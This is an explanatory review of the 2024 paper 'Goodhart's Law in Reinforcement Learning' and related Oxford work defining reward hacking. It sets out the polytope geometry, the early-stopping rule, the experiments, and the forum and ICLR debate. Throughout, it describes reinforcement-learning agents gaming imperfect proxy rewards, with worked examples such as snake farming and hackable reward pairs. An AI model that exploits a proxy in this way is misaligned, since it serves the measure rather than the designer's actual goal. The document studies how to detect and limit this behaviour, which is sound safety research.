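# The reception of "Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" and its place in research on reward hacking

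## What the paper argues and how it was published

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) is a machine learning paper by Jacek Karwowski, Oliver Hayman, Xingjian Bai, Klaus Kiendlhofer, Charlie Griffin and Joar Skalse. It concerns programs that learn to maximise an imperfect measure of what their designer wants. In some cases, as a program gets better at scoring well on the measure, it first gets better at achieving the designer's real goal and then gets worse. The authors explain this pattern using the geometry of the set of all possible behaviours, and they use the same geometry to derive a rule for when to stop training.

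The work came out of AI Safety Hub Labs, a student research programme in Oxford, with Skalse as mentor. The programme matches students with mentors for research on AI safety, according to *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs*, Open Philanthropy's short notice of a grant to it. *Five projects from AI Safety Hub Labs 2023* describes the summer 2023 round, in which groups of three to five people spent 12 weeks on a project under a more senior researcher. Karwowski, a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford, worked on Goodhart's law with Skalse and others in 2022 and 2023. Skalse was also a doctoral student there, working mainly on how machines can learn reward functions, according to AIhub's *Joar Skalse*.

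*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* appeared online as a preprint on 13 October 2023. Three days later the authors posted a shorter account under the same title on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. They presented the finished paper as a poster at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences.

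### Goodhart's law and reinforcement learning

Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Karwowski and colleagues use the example of exams. Marks reflect understanding fairly well when little depends on them, but students under enough pressure to get good marks may cheat, which raises their marks without improving their understanding.

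Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns which actions earn it the most reward. The usual mathematical model is a Markov decision process (MDP). In each state, the agent takes an action, receives a reward that depends on the state and the action, and moves to a new state with some probability. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The return of a policy, written J, is its expected total reward after discounting. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. Karwowski and colleagues assume throughout that there are finitely many states and actions.

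A designer has to write the reward down or train a model to predict it from human judgements, and the result is likely to differ from what the designer wants. The paper therefore distinguishes the true reward, R0, which is what the designer wants, from the proxy reward, R1, on which the agent trains. It uses "Goodharting" to mean that the true return first rises and then falls as training optimises the proxy harder. This is a special case of reward hacking, in which an agent finds an unintended way to score well. People had collected many examples of reward hacking before 2023, but the forum post rightly notes that few of those examples included measurements of how the damage changed with the amount of optimisation, and that there was no mechanistic account of why the true return starts to fall.

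### Policies as points in a polytope

Return is an awkward function of the policy, because changing what the agent does in one state changes how often it reaches all the others. The authors get round this by describing each policy by its occupancy measure, a list with one number for every pair of state and action:

η(s, a) = the sum over all steps t of γ^t × (the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

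A policy's occupancy measure is how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Converting a policy to its occupancy measure loses nothing important, since the policy can be recovered in every state the agent visits.

A policy's return is the sum of each entry of its occupancy measure η multiplied by the reward for that state and action, or J(π) = η · R. For any fixed reward, return is therefore a linear function of η. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope Ω, a convex shape with flat sides. Its corners all come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Finding the best policy for a reward means finding the point of Ω that lies furthest in the direction of R, which is a linear programming problem.

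With |S| states and |A| actions, an occupancy measure has |S| × |A| entries, but the discounted visits to each state must balance the discounted arrivals, so Ω has only |S| × (|A| − 1) dimensions. Any part of a reward perpendicular to those dimensions adds the same amount to every policy's return and cannot affect which policy is better. Karwowski and colleagues remove that part by projecting the reward onto those dimensions (they write the projection M), and they measure how far apart two rewards are by the angle θ between their projections. This angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It belongs to a family of reward distances called STARC metrics, which Skalse had developed with other co-authors. Commenters on the forum post questioned whether an angle captures what goes wrong in real cases.

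The paper illustrates this with a two-state MDP. A smaller case, with one state, three actions and a discount factor of 0, is easier to follow by hand. Only the immediate reward counts, so the occupancy measure is the list of probabilities of the three actions, and Ω is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Let the proxy reward for the three actions be (1, 0.8, −1.8). These numbers add up to zero, so the proxy is already parallel to the plane of the triangle and the projection leaves it unchanged. Its length is about 2.21.

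### Why the true return turns

Steepest ascent starts somewhere inside Ω and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to roughly follow it, because it resembles common gradient methods.

In the interior of the polytope, no constraint blocks the path, so it runs straight along the projected proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, each step also raises the true return. Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope, which means the agent has stopped taking some action in some state and can't reduce its use of that action any further. The path then turns to follow the proxy's projection onto that face, because the proxy return now rises fastest in that direction. The new direction may be more than 90 degrees away from the true reward, in which case the true return starts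 to fall while the proxy return keeps rising.

In the three-action case, steepest ascent starts from the uniform policy, which takes each action a third of the time. It shifts probability away from the third action until none is left, reaching the edge of the triangle at about (0.52, 0.48, 0). It then moves along the edge to the corner (1, 0, 0), where the proxy reward is highest.

Suppose two designers both train on this proxy. In case A, the true reward is (0, 1, −1), so the designer prefers the second action. In case B, it is (1, 0, −1), so the designer prefers the first.

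| Point on the path | Action probabilities | Proxy return | True return, case A | True return, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge of the triangle | (0.52, 0.48, 0) | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| End | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Goodharting occurs in case A, even though the angle between the true reward and the proxy is only about 34 degrees. The true return rises over the first nine tenths of the proxy gain, but the last tenth cancels the whole improvement. To compare such drops across environments, the authors rescale returns so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then subtract the true return at full optimisation from its peak to get the "normalised drop height". True returns in case A run from −1 to 1, so the peak of 0.48 becomes 0.74, the final 0 becomes 0.5, and the drop is about 0.24. In case B the true return never falls.

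The path is identical in both cases, so someone who sees only the proxy cannot tell which designer they are working for. Any remedy has to deal with this problem.

The true return can fall along a face only if the angle between the two rewards exceeds the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to that face. In the triangle, the proxy is about 3.7 degrees off the perpendicular to the edge, so the true return could fall there even if the true reward differed only slightly from the proxy. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. In case B, the true reward is about 26 degrees from the proxy, but the true return keeps rising because the true reward is tilted away from the perpendicular rather than toward it.

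Proposition 3 of the paper states that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along a path of steepest ascent. The proof is by contradiction. If some stretch gained faster than the one before it, a straight shortcut across the two would have gained faster than the earlier stretch, and steepest ascent would have taken it. The path therefore meets later faces at angles closer and closer to a right angle, so a smaller disagreement between the proxy and true rewards is enough to make the true return fall. The paper uses this to explain why more optimisation, which means a longer path, makes Goodharting more likely, and why a closer proxy makes it less likely.

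### The stopping rule

A designer who doesn't know the true reward may still be willing to limit how wrong the proxy could be by assuming that the projected angle is at most θ. The true reward could then be anything in a cone around the proxy, and the cautious choice is to stop optimizing as soon as the next step would lower the return for some reward in that cone.

Theorem 1 makes the test exact. Take two policies, A and B. Some reward within θ of the proxy prefers A to B if and only if

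(J₁(B) − J₁(A)) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin(θ) × ‖MR₁‖

Here J₁ is the proxy return. The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance in Ω when moving from A to B, and the right side is sin θ times the length of the projected proxy. Let α be the angle between the direction of movement and the proxy. The worst reward in the cone tilts a further θ away from the movement, so moving lowers that reward if α + θ is more than 90 degrees. This is equivalent to cos α < sin θ, and cos α times the length of the projected proxy is the proxy gain per unit of distance.

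Corollary 1 turns the test into a stopping rule. Training ends at the first policy from which the next step would gain less than that threshold. If the gain per unit of distance only decreases, as it does under steepest ascent, this policy has the best worst-case true return of any on the path. The corollary is the better guide for implementation, because the paper's pseudocode has the inequality in its loop reversed. Run as printed, the pseudocode would halt the three-action example before the first step.

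If θ is 35 degrees in that example, just enough to cover both designers, the threshold is 0.57 × 2.21, or about 1.27. The proxy gains 2.21 per unit of distance on the way to the edge, so training continues. It gains only 0.14 along the edge, which is below the threshold, so training stops at (0.52, 0.48, 0). The designer in case A keeps a true return of 0.48, which would have fallen to zero without the stopping rule. The designer in case B also ends with about half of the available return, but would have had all of it without the rule.

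The rule would let training continue along the edge only if θ were below about 3.7 degrees. A designer in case A who was that confident in the proxy would be wrong, and the rule would not protect them. Karwowski and colleagues accept that if the stated θ is too small, the result can be as bad as ordinary training in the worst case, whereas a θ that is too large only reduces the return somewhat.

Proposition 4 covers all policies, not only those on a single training path. Under this proposition, the policy with the best worst-case true return is the one that maximizes the proxy return minus a penalty on the part of the occupancy measure that points away from the proxy.

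The authors also bound the regret of stopping early, which is the true return lost compared with the best policy. For rewards of length 1, the loss is at most the diameter of Ω minus cos θ times the distance between the first policy and the last. The bound is loose, at least in the triangle. In case A, with θ set to the actual angle, the bound is about 1.07 and the actual loss is about 0.37.

### How often it happens, and what stopping costs

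To see how common Goodharting is, the authors ran a large sweep over small artificial environments. Some were square grids, up to 14 by 14, with terminal states in two corners. Others were grids with a cliff along the bottom, where an agent walking beside the drop slips half the time. The sweep also included MDPs with random transitions and between 2 and 512 states, and tree-shaped MDPs up to nine levels deep. The authors also varied the discount factor and the share of rewards set to zero.

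For each environment, the researchers drew two random rewards and treated one as the true reward. They blended it with the other in different proportions to make ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward. Because two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular, the proxies ranged from very near the true reward to nearly unrelated to it.

Exact steepest ascent required too much computation for this, so the authors used two standard training methods with adjustable optimisation pressure. Maximal causal entropy gives the agent a bonus for randomness and shrinks the bonus as pressure rises. Boltzmann rationality estimates how good each action would be under optimal play and favours better actions more strongly as pressure rises. In the three-action example, the two methods coincide and round off the corner in the path, so the true return in case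 A peaks at about 0.41 instead of 0.48 before falling back to zero.

The sweep gave 30,400 data points, and the true return dropped in 19.3% of them. The authors overstate this result when they call Goodharting "pervasive" in the heading over the experiment, and when they write in the introduction that it occurs "with high probability" for a wide range of environments and pairs of rewards. Their description beside that percentage, "common (albeit not universal)", is better.

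Even the 19.3% figure needs careful reading. It counts drops of any size, and small drops were far more common than large ones. It also depends on the mix of environments and on how the authors spaced the proxies, since more distant proxies would presumably have produced a higher figure. Nobody designs a reward by drawing numbers at random, so the percentage is weak evidence about how often Goodharting happens in practice, though it does establish that the effect can occur without a contrived example.

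In follow-up runs on random MDPs, the drop grew with the projected angle, as the geometry predicts, but the angle accounted for only about 8% of the variation. The peak tended to come later with closer proxies. The authors found no significant link between the number of states and the size of the drop. They call the effect of the number of actions surprisingly significant, but it is only statistically significant, with a weak correlation of −0.06.

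Early stopping removed every drop in the main sweep, as the theorem guarantees, but it also sacrificed true reward. Average losses ranged from about 10% in the random MDPs to about 44% in the cliff grids, which the authors call somewhat surprising. In the random MDPs the median loss was close to zero, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the average loss. In every type of environment, some runs lost nearly all the true reward.

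Stopping early can also leave the designer better off, as in case A. For the runs with a drop, the authors fitted a straight line relating the loss from early stopping to the size of the drop avoided. The fit is rather noisy, but the line crosses zero at a drop of roughly 0.21, which implies that stopping early improves the return only when Goodharting would have lowered it by more than a fifth of the full range of returns. Most runs had no drop, and in those the rule could only lower the return or leave it unchanged. The authors recommend the rule for situations where avoiding Goodharting matters more than performance, a limitation that the ICLR reviewers also discussed.

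The authors suggest one way to recover some of the lost reward. An appendix sketches an algorithm that consults a better source on the true reward whenever the rule would halt training, then continues with an improved proxy and a smaller θ. They prove that it ends at the best policy for the true reward if the source's answers become exact in the limit, but they report no experiments with it. In the three-action case, it would be enough to ask the designer once, at the edge of the triangle, whether they prefer the first action or the second.

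## How forum readers and ICLR reviewers responded

Most of the public argument about the paper was in the comments on Karwowski and colleagues' forum post. The post also appeared on LessWrong, a larger site that shares posts with the Alignment Forum. Some readers doubted that the paper captured the central idea of Goodhart's law, and others doubted that anyone could use the stopping rule.

### Generalisation or approximation

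John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, liked the mathematics but thought it missed the central problem. Goodhart's law, Wentworth wrote, is "about generalization, not approximation".

The argument behind the slogan is short. Suppose a proxy utility is never more than ε away from the true utility, whatever the option. Someone who picks the option with the highest proxy utility does worst if the proxy undervalues the best option by ε and overvalues the chosen one by ε. The loss can then reach 2ε, but no more. A proxy that is nearly right everywhere is therefore safe to maximise, and serious trouble needs a proxy that is badly wrong somewhere. (A badly wrong proxy doesn't always cause trouble. In case B of the three-action example, the proxy is off by 0.8 on two of the three actions, but the best action is still the same.)

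Wentworth gave two familiar stories as evidence. The British offered a reward for dead snakes, and people began to farm snakes. Soviet planners rewarded factories for the number of nails they made, and the factories made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Each measure worked within the range of behaviour the officials had in mind and failed completely outside it, so neither was just slightly off. Wentworth objected that the stopping rule assumes away this kind of failure by starting from a bound on the angle θ between the true reward and the proxy.

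In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) discussed the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. A commenter objected with the same slogan and the same 2ε argument, that a difference that stays slight everywhere does little harm. When another reader asked what this changed, the commenter replied that two agents may have very different ideas of what would satisfy one agent's values in extreme, unfamiliar circumstances.

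One of the paper's co-authors replied to Wentworth that the angle compares the two rewards over all state-action pairs and weights every pair equally. People usually judge a proxy on the behaviour they have seen, which covers only a few of those pairs. According to the co-author, many cases of Goodharting involve rewards that seem close because they agree on familiar behaviour but are far apart by the paper's measure.

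In the snake bounty example, suppose a villager can hunt wild snakes, farm snakes or do nothing. The bounty pays 1, 3 and 0 for these actions, and their true value to the government is 1, −1 and 0. As long as villagers only hunt or do nothing, the bounty equals the true value. Over all three actions, the projected angle between the two rewards is about 131 degrees, and a government that knew this would not have offered the bounty.

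With these numbers, steepest ascent from the uniform policy lowers the true return from the first step. A real bounty of this kind could work for a while, but only because nobody had thought of farming yet. In the paper's geometry, the agent has every action available from the start, so the paper doesn't cover cases where the true return falls because the agent discovers a new trick.

### What a small angle guarantees

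A version of Wentworth's own argument works for the angle. Let r₀ and r₁ be the projected true and proxy rewards, rescaled so that both have length 1. Let η₀ be the occupancy measure of the best policy for the true reward, and η₁ that of the best policy for the proxy. The regret from optimising the proxy fully is

r₀ · (η₀ − η₁) = (r₀ − r₁) · (η₀ − η₁) + r₁ · (η₀ − η₁)

The last term can't be positive, because η₁ has the highest proxy return of any point in Ω. The term before it is at most the distance between the two rewards times the distance between the two occupancy measures. Two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart, so

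regret ≤ 2 sin(θ/2) × diameter(Ω)

In case A of the three-action example, this bound is 0.82 and the actual regret is 0.71. As the angle θ shrinks to zero, the regret must shrink too, so in any given environment a small enough θ guarantees a good outcome. This partly answers Wentworth's objection. A bound on θ covers all behaviour, familiar or not, and no small bound would have been true in the snake and nail stories.

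But "small enough" can be very small. Another reader suspected that two rewards might look aligned only because they agree on the "vast volume of highly improbable states" while disagreeing on the likely ones. This can happen even in a simple environment.

In a simple example, an agent starts in one of 101 states and chooses once between two actions. It starts in one common state 99% of the time and in each of 100 rare states 0.01% of the time. In every state, the true reward is 1 for the first action and −1 for the second. The proxy reward is the same except in the common state, where the signs are reversed. The angle between the two rewards is only about 11 degrees, because they agree in 100 of the 101 states. Yet the best policy for the proxy has a true return of −0.98, on a scale from −1 (worst possible) to 1 (best).

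The bound still holds here, but it is useless because it allows a regret of 0.28, while the whole range of true returns is only 0.14. The bound is this loose because the polytope is long in one direction and extremely thin in a hundred others, and the angle weights them all equally.

The reader who raised this suggested measuring closeness by expected utility over the futures that will actually happen. That would fix the 101-state example but bring back the snake problem, since optimisation changes which futures happen. The co-author defended even weighting on the grounds that it "follows naturally from the math" and captures something about generalisation, because two rewards have to be similar across most states and actions to count as close. Both have a point, since even weighting takes account of snake farms before anyone builds one but also counts many situations that hardly ever arise.

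The same reader's more basic worry was that a practical proxy is always a function of some compressed description of the world, rather than a list of numbers for every state. A tiny change in the description can correspond to a big change in the world. The paper assumes a finite list of states, so it doesn't address this.

### Where the bound on θ would come from

One reader asked how a designer would get an upper bound on θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest two ways in their discussion section. If an algorithm learned the proxy from data, the designer might estimate θ from the algorithm and the amount of data. If the designer has an expensive but reliable way to evaluate the true reward, such as expert judgement, they might estimate θ directly.

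Either way, the accuracy of the estimate is limited by how well it covers the possible states and actions. An expert who rates a sample of what villagers currently do will not see a snake farm if nobody has started one yet. Estimating the angle properly would require sampling behaviour that no current policy produces, which takes either a complete list of possible actions or the ability to imagine the missing ones.

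"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" warns in its introduction that optimising a policy against a learned reward amounts to a shift in distribution, so a reward that is accurate on its training data may still lead to bad behaviour, which is very close to Wentworth's point. In the thread, the co-author described the work as a step towards a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (training against a reward model built from people's judgements) that provably avoids Goodharting, and admitted that many of the numbers it needs are "quite hard to approximate". On that view, the results are mainly useful where training can alternate with fresh checks on the true reward, as in the algorithm in the paper's appendix.

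Wentworth's objection limits how the theorem can be used but doesn't show that it is false. Using the theorem to decide when to stop optimising requires a bound on θ, and getting that bound means solving much of the generalisation problem first.

### Occupancy measures and language models

One commenter, who had used occupancy measures during a PhD to prove theorems about power-seeking, called the geometric view "a really cool insight" that MDP theorists had "massively overlooked". The commenter also listed several doubts but admitted to not having read the paper yet.

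The commenter called drawing rewards at random "an extremely dubious assumption". Random rewards are usually far apart, which makes Goodharting look like the normal case. This is a fair criticism of the paper's 19.3% figure, but it doesn't affect the stopping rule, which covers every true reward within the stated angle.

The commenter also criticized the known guarantees for a policy that is optimal for an approximate reward. In the commenter's view, the best bounds are about 2/(1 − γ) times the largest gap between the true and approximate rewards in any state, "which is horrible". This matches Wentworth's 2ε, since an error of ε at every step can add up to ε/(1 − γ) over a discounted future. With γ at 0.99, the multiplier is 200, but returns can also reach 100 if every reward lies between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.01 at every step lowers the return by at most 2. The bound becomes useless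 when the returns of the best and worst policies differ by much less than 100, much as in the 101-state example.

The commenter's warning about language models is harder to answer. The commenter wrote that training a language model by reinforcement learning is "probably extremely dissimilar" from climbing directly through the polytope, so the paper can't show that the same mechanism causes Goodharting there. Karwowski and colleagues say only that they expect most training methods to roughly follow steepest ascent, and all their experiments use small environments where they can compute the policies almost exactly. In a language model, the state is all the text so far, and there are far too many possible texts to list. The model also uses the same weights in every state, so training that changes its behaviour in one state changes it in others.

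Theorem 1 doesn't depend on the path training takes, because it compares any two policies. "Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" notes that if the proxy gain per unit of distance doesn't steadily decrease, the stopping rule may end training at a worse point than it could have, but it still prevents Goodharting. The warning therefore mainly weakens the explanation of why the true return starts to fall.

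This commenter raised two smaller points. The first was whether a path could follow the boundary for a while and then move parallel to the proxy again. Proposition 3 rules this out, because the proxy gain per unit of distance would have to go back up. The second was that a policy can't always be recovered from its occupancy measure. That is true if the measure records only states. The three-action example has only one state, so such a measure would be the same for every policy. The paper's measure also records actions, and the commenter accepted the correction.

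### Whether the rule stops too soon

Another reader guessed that early stopping would "stop so early as to be useless", and gave the video game Mario as an example. The proxy reward adds a point for each step right and subtracts one for each step left, while the true reward gives Mario points for falling into a pit. An agent that presses buttons at random stays near the start and never reaches the pit, so a little training on the proxy makes a fall more likely. With more training, Mario learns to jump over the pit and a fall becomes less likely. If the rule has to protect against every possible true reward that improves at first, it must stop training before Mario clears the first obstacle.

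The replier said this was partly right in spirit, but that the rule only has to protect against reward functions within the angle θ, so a tight enough bound would exclude a reward function that only rewards falling into pits. The replier added that the paper works with directions in occupancy-measure space, whereas the Mario example seems to assume directions in policy space, and that this builds in some assumptions about foresight. The replier knew of some theoretical and empirical ideas for getting the bound but did not yet think highly of any of them.

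This deals with the extreme case but not milder ones. A reward for moving right plus a bonus for falling into the pit may well lie inside the cone, and the rule has to guard against that too. The 101-state environment shows how much improvement such caution can sacrifice. If the proxy there is exactly right but the designer knows only that θ is below 6 degrees, steepest ascent quickly settles the choice in all the rare states. After that, the gain per unit of distance is too low for the rule to allow further training, which stops with about 1% of the available improvement.

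The paper's own measurements fall between the two positions, with average losses that make the rule expensive but not useless.

The reader who asked about the bound on θ also raised two questions about the policies that the rule produces. The path turns where the probability of some action reaches zero, so a policy that stops at an early turn still chooses among many actions, which could make the agent unpredictable. The rule also protects only the expected return, so single runs can still go badly. Both points hold in the three-action example, where the rule stops at a policy that picks the first action 52% of the time and the second 48%. In case A the designer's expected return is 0.48, but each run returns either 1 or 0, and slightly more than half return 0. The reader suggested treating the method as one safety measure among several, which seems right.

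### The metric and the word "provably"

The co-author who replied to Wentworth also claimed in the thread that all earlier distances between rewards were only pseudometrics and that the projected angle was the first true metric. This claim did not hold up. A pseudometric can give a distance of zero to rewards that aren't equivalent. Two rewards are equivalent for many purposes if they differ only in scale and in potential shaping, which picks a number Φ for each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward. Over a whole run these additions cancel except for the value at the start, so they change every policy's return by the same amount.

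A reader who had given feedback on a draft disagreed, pointing out that the STARC family already includes full metrics, as does an earlier distance called EPIC, as long as the underlying distance covers all states and actions. The angle also corresponds one to one with a straight-line distance between suitably standardised rewards. The co-author had misremembered how EPIC works and conceded that this made the point "much less useful". The mistake does not affect the paper, because Karwowski and colleagues had already described the angle as a STARC metric in the October 2023 preprint.

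One reader strongly downvoted the post because its summary mentions "two methods for provably avoiding Goodharting". The reader objected that such sentences falsely imply that mathematical precision applies to a chaotic world, and could have very bad consequences if someone misunderstood them. The post states the conditions further down, but the summary omits them. Writing "provably, given a bound on θ" would have added five words.

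Other readers were much more positive. One, who had already talked to the authors in person, called the work "one of the best technical articulations of Goodhart I've encountered". Another took it as a formal version of Scott Alexander's essay on how things that usually correlate stop doing so at the extremes. The post by Karwowski and colleagues reached a score of 126, so the strong downvote was not typical.

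### The ICLR decision and the two versions

ICLR accepted the paper by Karwowski and colleagues as a poster. In the published version, they thank Oliver Sourbut, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, Sam Staton and the anonymous reviewers for detailed feedback, but don't attribute specific changes to any of them.

The published version makes only small changes to the preprint and keeps its theorems, main experiments and headline numbers. The most visible correction is to the definition of normalised drop height. In the preprint, Karwowski and colleagues subtracted the peak true return from the final one, which makes every drop negative, even though they counted a drop as a value above zero. The published definition corrects the order of subtraction, but an appendix still has the old sign. Karwowski and colleagues also tidied the proof that Ω is a polytope, repaired a broken reference to a figure, and labelled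 the losses from early stopping as percentages.

Besides the reversed inequality in the pseudocode, several small errors remain in the published text. The formula for recovering a policy from its occupancy measure has an extra factor of 1 − γ, so the action probabilities in a state add up to one only if γ is zero. In the proof of Proposition 4, the authors call a minimum of linear functions convex. It is concave, as their conclusion requires, and the conclusion is correct.

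The mistake in Theorem 1 matters more. Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for any θ up to 180 degrees, but it holds only up to 90. Beyond that, sin θ falls, so the threshold for stopping gets lower as the proxy gets worse. At 180 degrees, the true reward could be the opposite of the proxy, and training under the stated rule would still run to the end.

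## Skalse's definition of reward hacking and the Oxford theory of misspecified rewards

Before Karwowski and colleagues asked when optimising a proxy starts to do harm, Skalse had worked on whether it can do harm at all. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking and proved that almost any imperfect proxy is open to it. Skalse was the only author at Oxford. Nikolaus Howe worked at Mila in Montreal, and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Krueger at Cambridge.

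### Hackable pairs

Two rewards are hackable if they rank some two policies in strictly opposite orders. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ with

J₀(π) > J₀(π′) and J₁(π) < J₁(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward form an unhackable pair if switching from one policy to another can never raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may give the same return to policies whose true returns differ. Whether a pair is unhackable depends on the environment and on which policies the agent could adopt.

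Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a clean attic a higher reward than a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner values more. A proxy that assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable, because it never gives a higher reward to a set of clean rooms that the owner values less.

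This simplification fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing has an expected return of 0.6 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans the kitchen has a return of 0 under the proxy and 1 under the owner's reward. The two rewards therefore rank these robots in opposite orders.

The main theorem generalises this. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same return, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one is trivial or the two are equivalent.

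The polytope Ω gives a short proof. Let r₀ and r₁ be the projected true and proxy rewards, rescaled to length 1. Start from a policy that takes every action with some probability, so that there is room to move in any direction within Ω, and take a small step in the direction r₁ − r₀. The proxy return changes in proportion to

r₁ · (r₁ − r₀) = 1 − cos θ

and the true return in proportion to

r₀ · (r₁ − r₀) = cos θ − 1

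If the projected angle θ is above zero, the step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. So a pair of non-trivial rewards is unhackable only if θ is zero.

The abstract of the 2022 paper mentions the exception for constant rewards but not the one for equivalent rewards. Karwowski and colleagues also omit the second exception when they cite the theorem, although the true reward is itself an unhackable proxy.

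Ruling out bad policies doesn't help much, because the theorem holds for any set of policies that contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with all the policies close enough to it. The set of all policies within ε of optimal contains such a subset, and so does the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

If the set of policies is finite, however, the step r₁ − r₀ will usually lead to a policy outside the set, and there are only finitely many pairs of policies to misrank. Skalse and colleagues prove that exceptions exist by gradually changing the true reward towards one that would reverse some ranking. Before any ranking reverses, two policies must tie, and at that point the original and changed rewards are unhackable without being equivalent. In the robot example, cutting the payment for the kitchen from 1 to 0 reverses no ranking of the sets of rooms. With a payment below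 0, the proxy would rank leaving the kitchen dirty above cleaning it.

In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a plain-language account of the paper, Skalse (2025) says that these exceptions come essentially from small perturbations of the original reward and are unlikely to be of much practical use. The robot example supports this view, since its exception disappears when the robot is allowed to randomise.

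The finite-set theorem also needed a small correction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, points out that the theorem fails if the occupancy measures of all the policies lie on one line, as they always do when there are only two policies. With two policies, any two rewards that each prefer one policy to the other either rank the policies the same way or are hackable.

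*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls Skalse's definition canonical and "particularly strict", but applies it to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for a learned proxy. With so few policies, unhackability is a weak condition, since it requires only that the two rewards don't strictly disagree about which policy is better.

### Why a hackable pair may never show a drop

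Every case of Goodharting involves a hackable pair, because the policy at the peak has a lower proxy return and a higher true return than the policy at the end. But a hackable pair doesn't always lead to Goodharting, as case B of the three-action example shows. The proxy there is (1, 0.8, −1.8) and the true reward is (1, 0, −1). Moving from the policy (0.5, 0, 0.5) to (0, 0.9, 0.1) raises the proxy return from −0.4 to 0.54 and lowers the true return from 0 to −0.1. The pair is therefore hackable, even though the three actions have the same order under both rewards.

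Steepest ascent never makes that move. From any starting point in the triangle, it shifts probability towards the first action, and the true return rises throughout. A pair of reward functions is hackable if a harmful change of policy exists anywhere in Ω, whereas Goodharting occurs only if the true return rises and then falls along the optimiser's own path. This difference explains why nearly every pair in the paper's sweep was hackable but only 19.3% of the runs showed a drop.

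Skalse and colleagues acknowledged this gap, writing that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They made no assumption about the path optimisation takes because optimisation in deep reinforcement learning is poorly understood, and an agent may suddenly jump to quite different behaviour. They also saw a drawback in treating the two rewards symmetrically. A policy with a low proxy return and a high true return can make a pair hackable, but this hardly matters if training would never find that policy. As an example, they note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

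Skalse et al. asked future researchers to study when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation. "Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" responds to that request. Its Theorem 1 applies the hackability test to one pair of policies at a time and to every true reward within an angle θ of the proxy.

The answer depends on knowing θ. Much of the other work by Skalse and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is relevant to whether θ can be known.

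### Which rewards the data can distinguish

Several rewards may fit the same data equally well, however much data there is. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain possible for the common kinds of data. In their framework, this ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose. Skalse's coauthors included Matthew Farrugia-Roberts at Melbourne, Stuart Russell at Berkeley and Adam Gleave at the research organisation FAR AI.

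Someone who acts Boltzmann-rationally chooses better actions more often, but not always. With unlimited data from watching such a person, a learner can recover the reward up to changes that preserve the ranking of all policies, so θ would be zero. Watching someone who always acts optimally reveals much less. In the three-action example, an agent who always picks the first action shows only that this action has the highest reward, and two rewards that agree on this can be almost 120 degrees apart.

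That gap does no harm if training runs to the end, because both rewards have the same best policy. But a designer who knew only that θ was below 120 degrees couldn't use the stopping rule.

Noise also helps when the data are comparisons between stretches of behaviour. If a judge errs more often when two options have closer returns, the error rate reveals how far apart the returns are. For example, the judge might pick the better option 73% of the time when the returns differ by 1 and 88% of the time when they differ by 2. A judge who never errs reveals only the order of the options, which isn't enough to choose between a sure thing and a gamble. Skalse and colleagues warn that learning from errors in this way depends heavily on unlimited data and on the errors having exactly the assumed form.

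Skalse and colleagues also prove a more discouraging result about new environments. Wherever the dynamics differ, a reward that fits the training environment perfectly may take any values in the new one, so a θ of zero in training guarantees nothing there. Suppose that in training an action leads to a good state or a bad state with equal probability. The learner may be unable to distinguish rewards of 1 and −1 for reaching those states from rewards of −100 and 100, since both pairs average zero. If it learns the second pair when the first is correct, and the action leads to the good state 60% of the time after deployment, the true rewards average 0.2 but the learned rewards average −20.

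### How far apart two rewards are

Since almost every imperfect proxy is hackable, a designer needs to know how bad the reversals can be. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) provided a family of distances for measuring this. Skalse and Abate wrote it with Sumeet Motwani and Erik Jenner at Berkeley, Lucy Farnik at Bristol, and Gleave.

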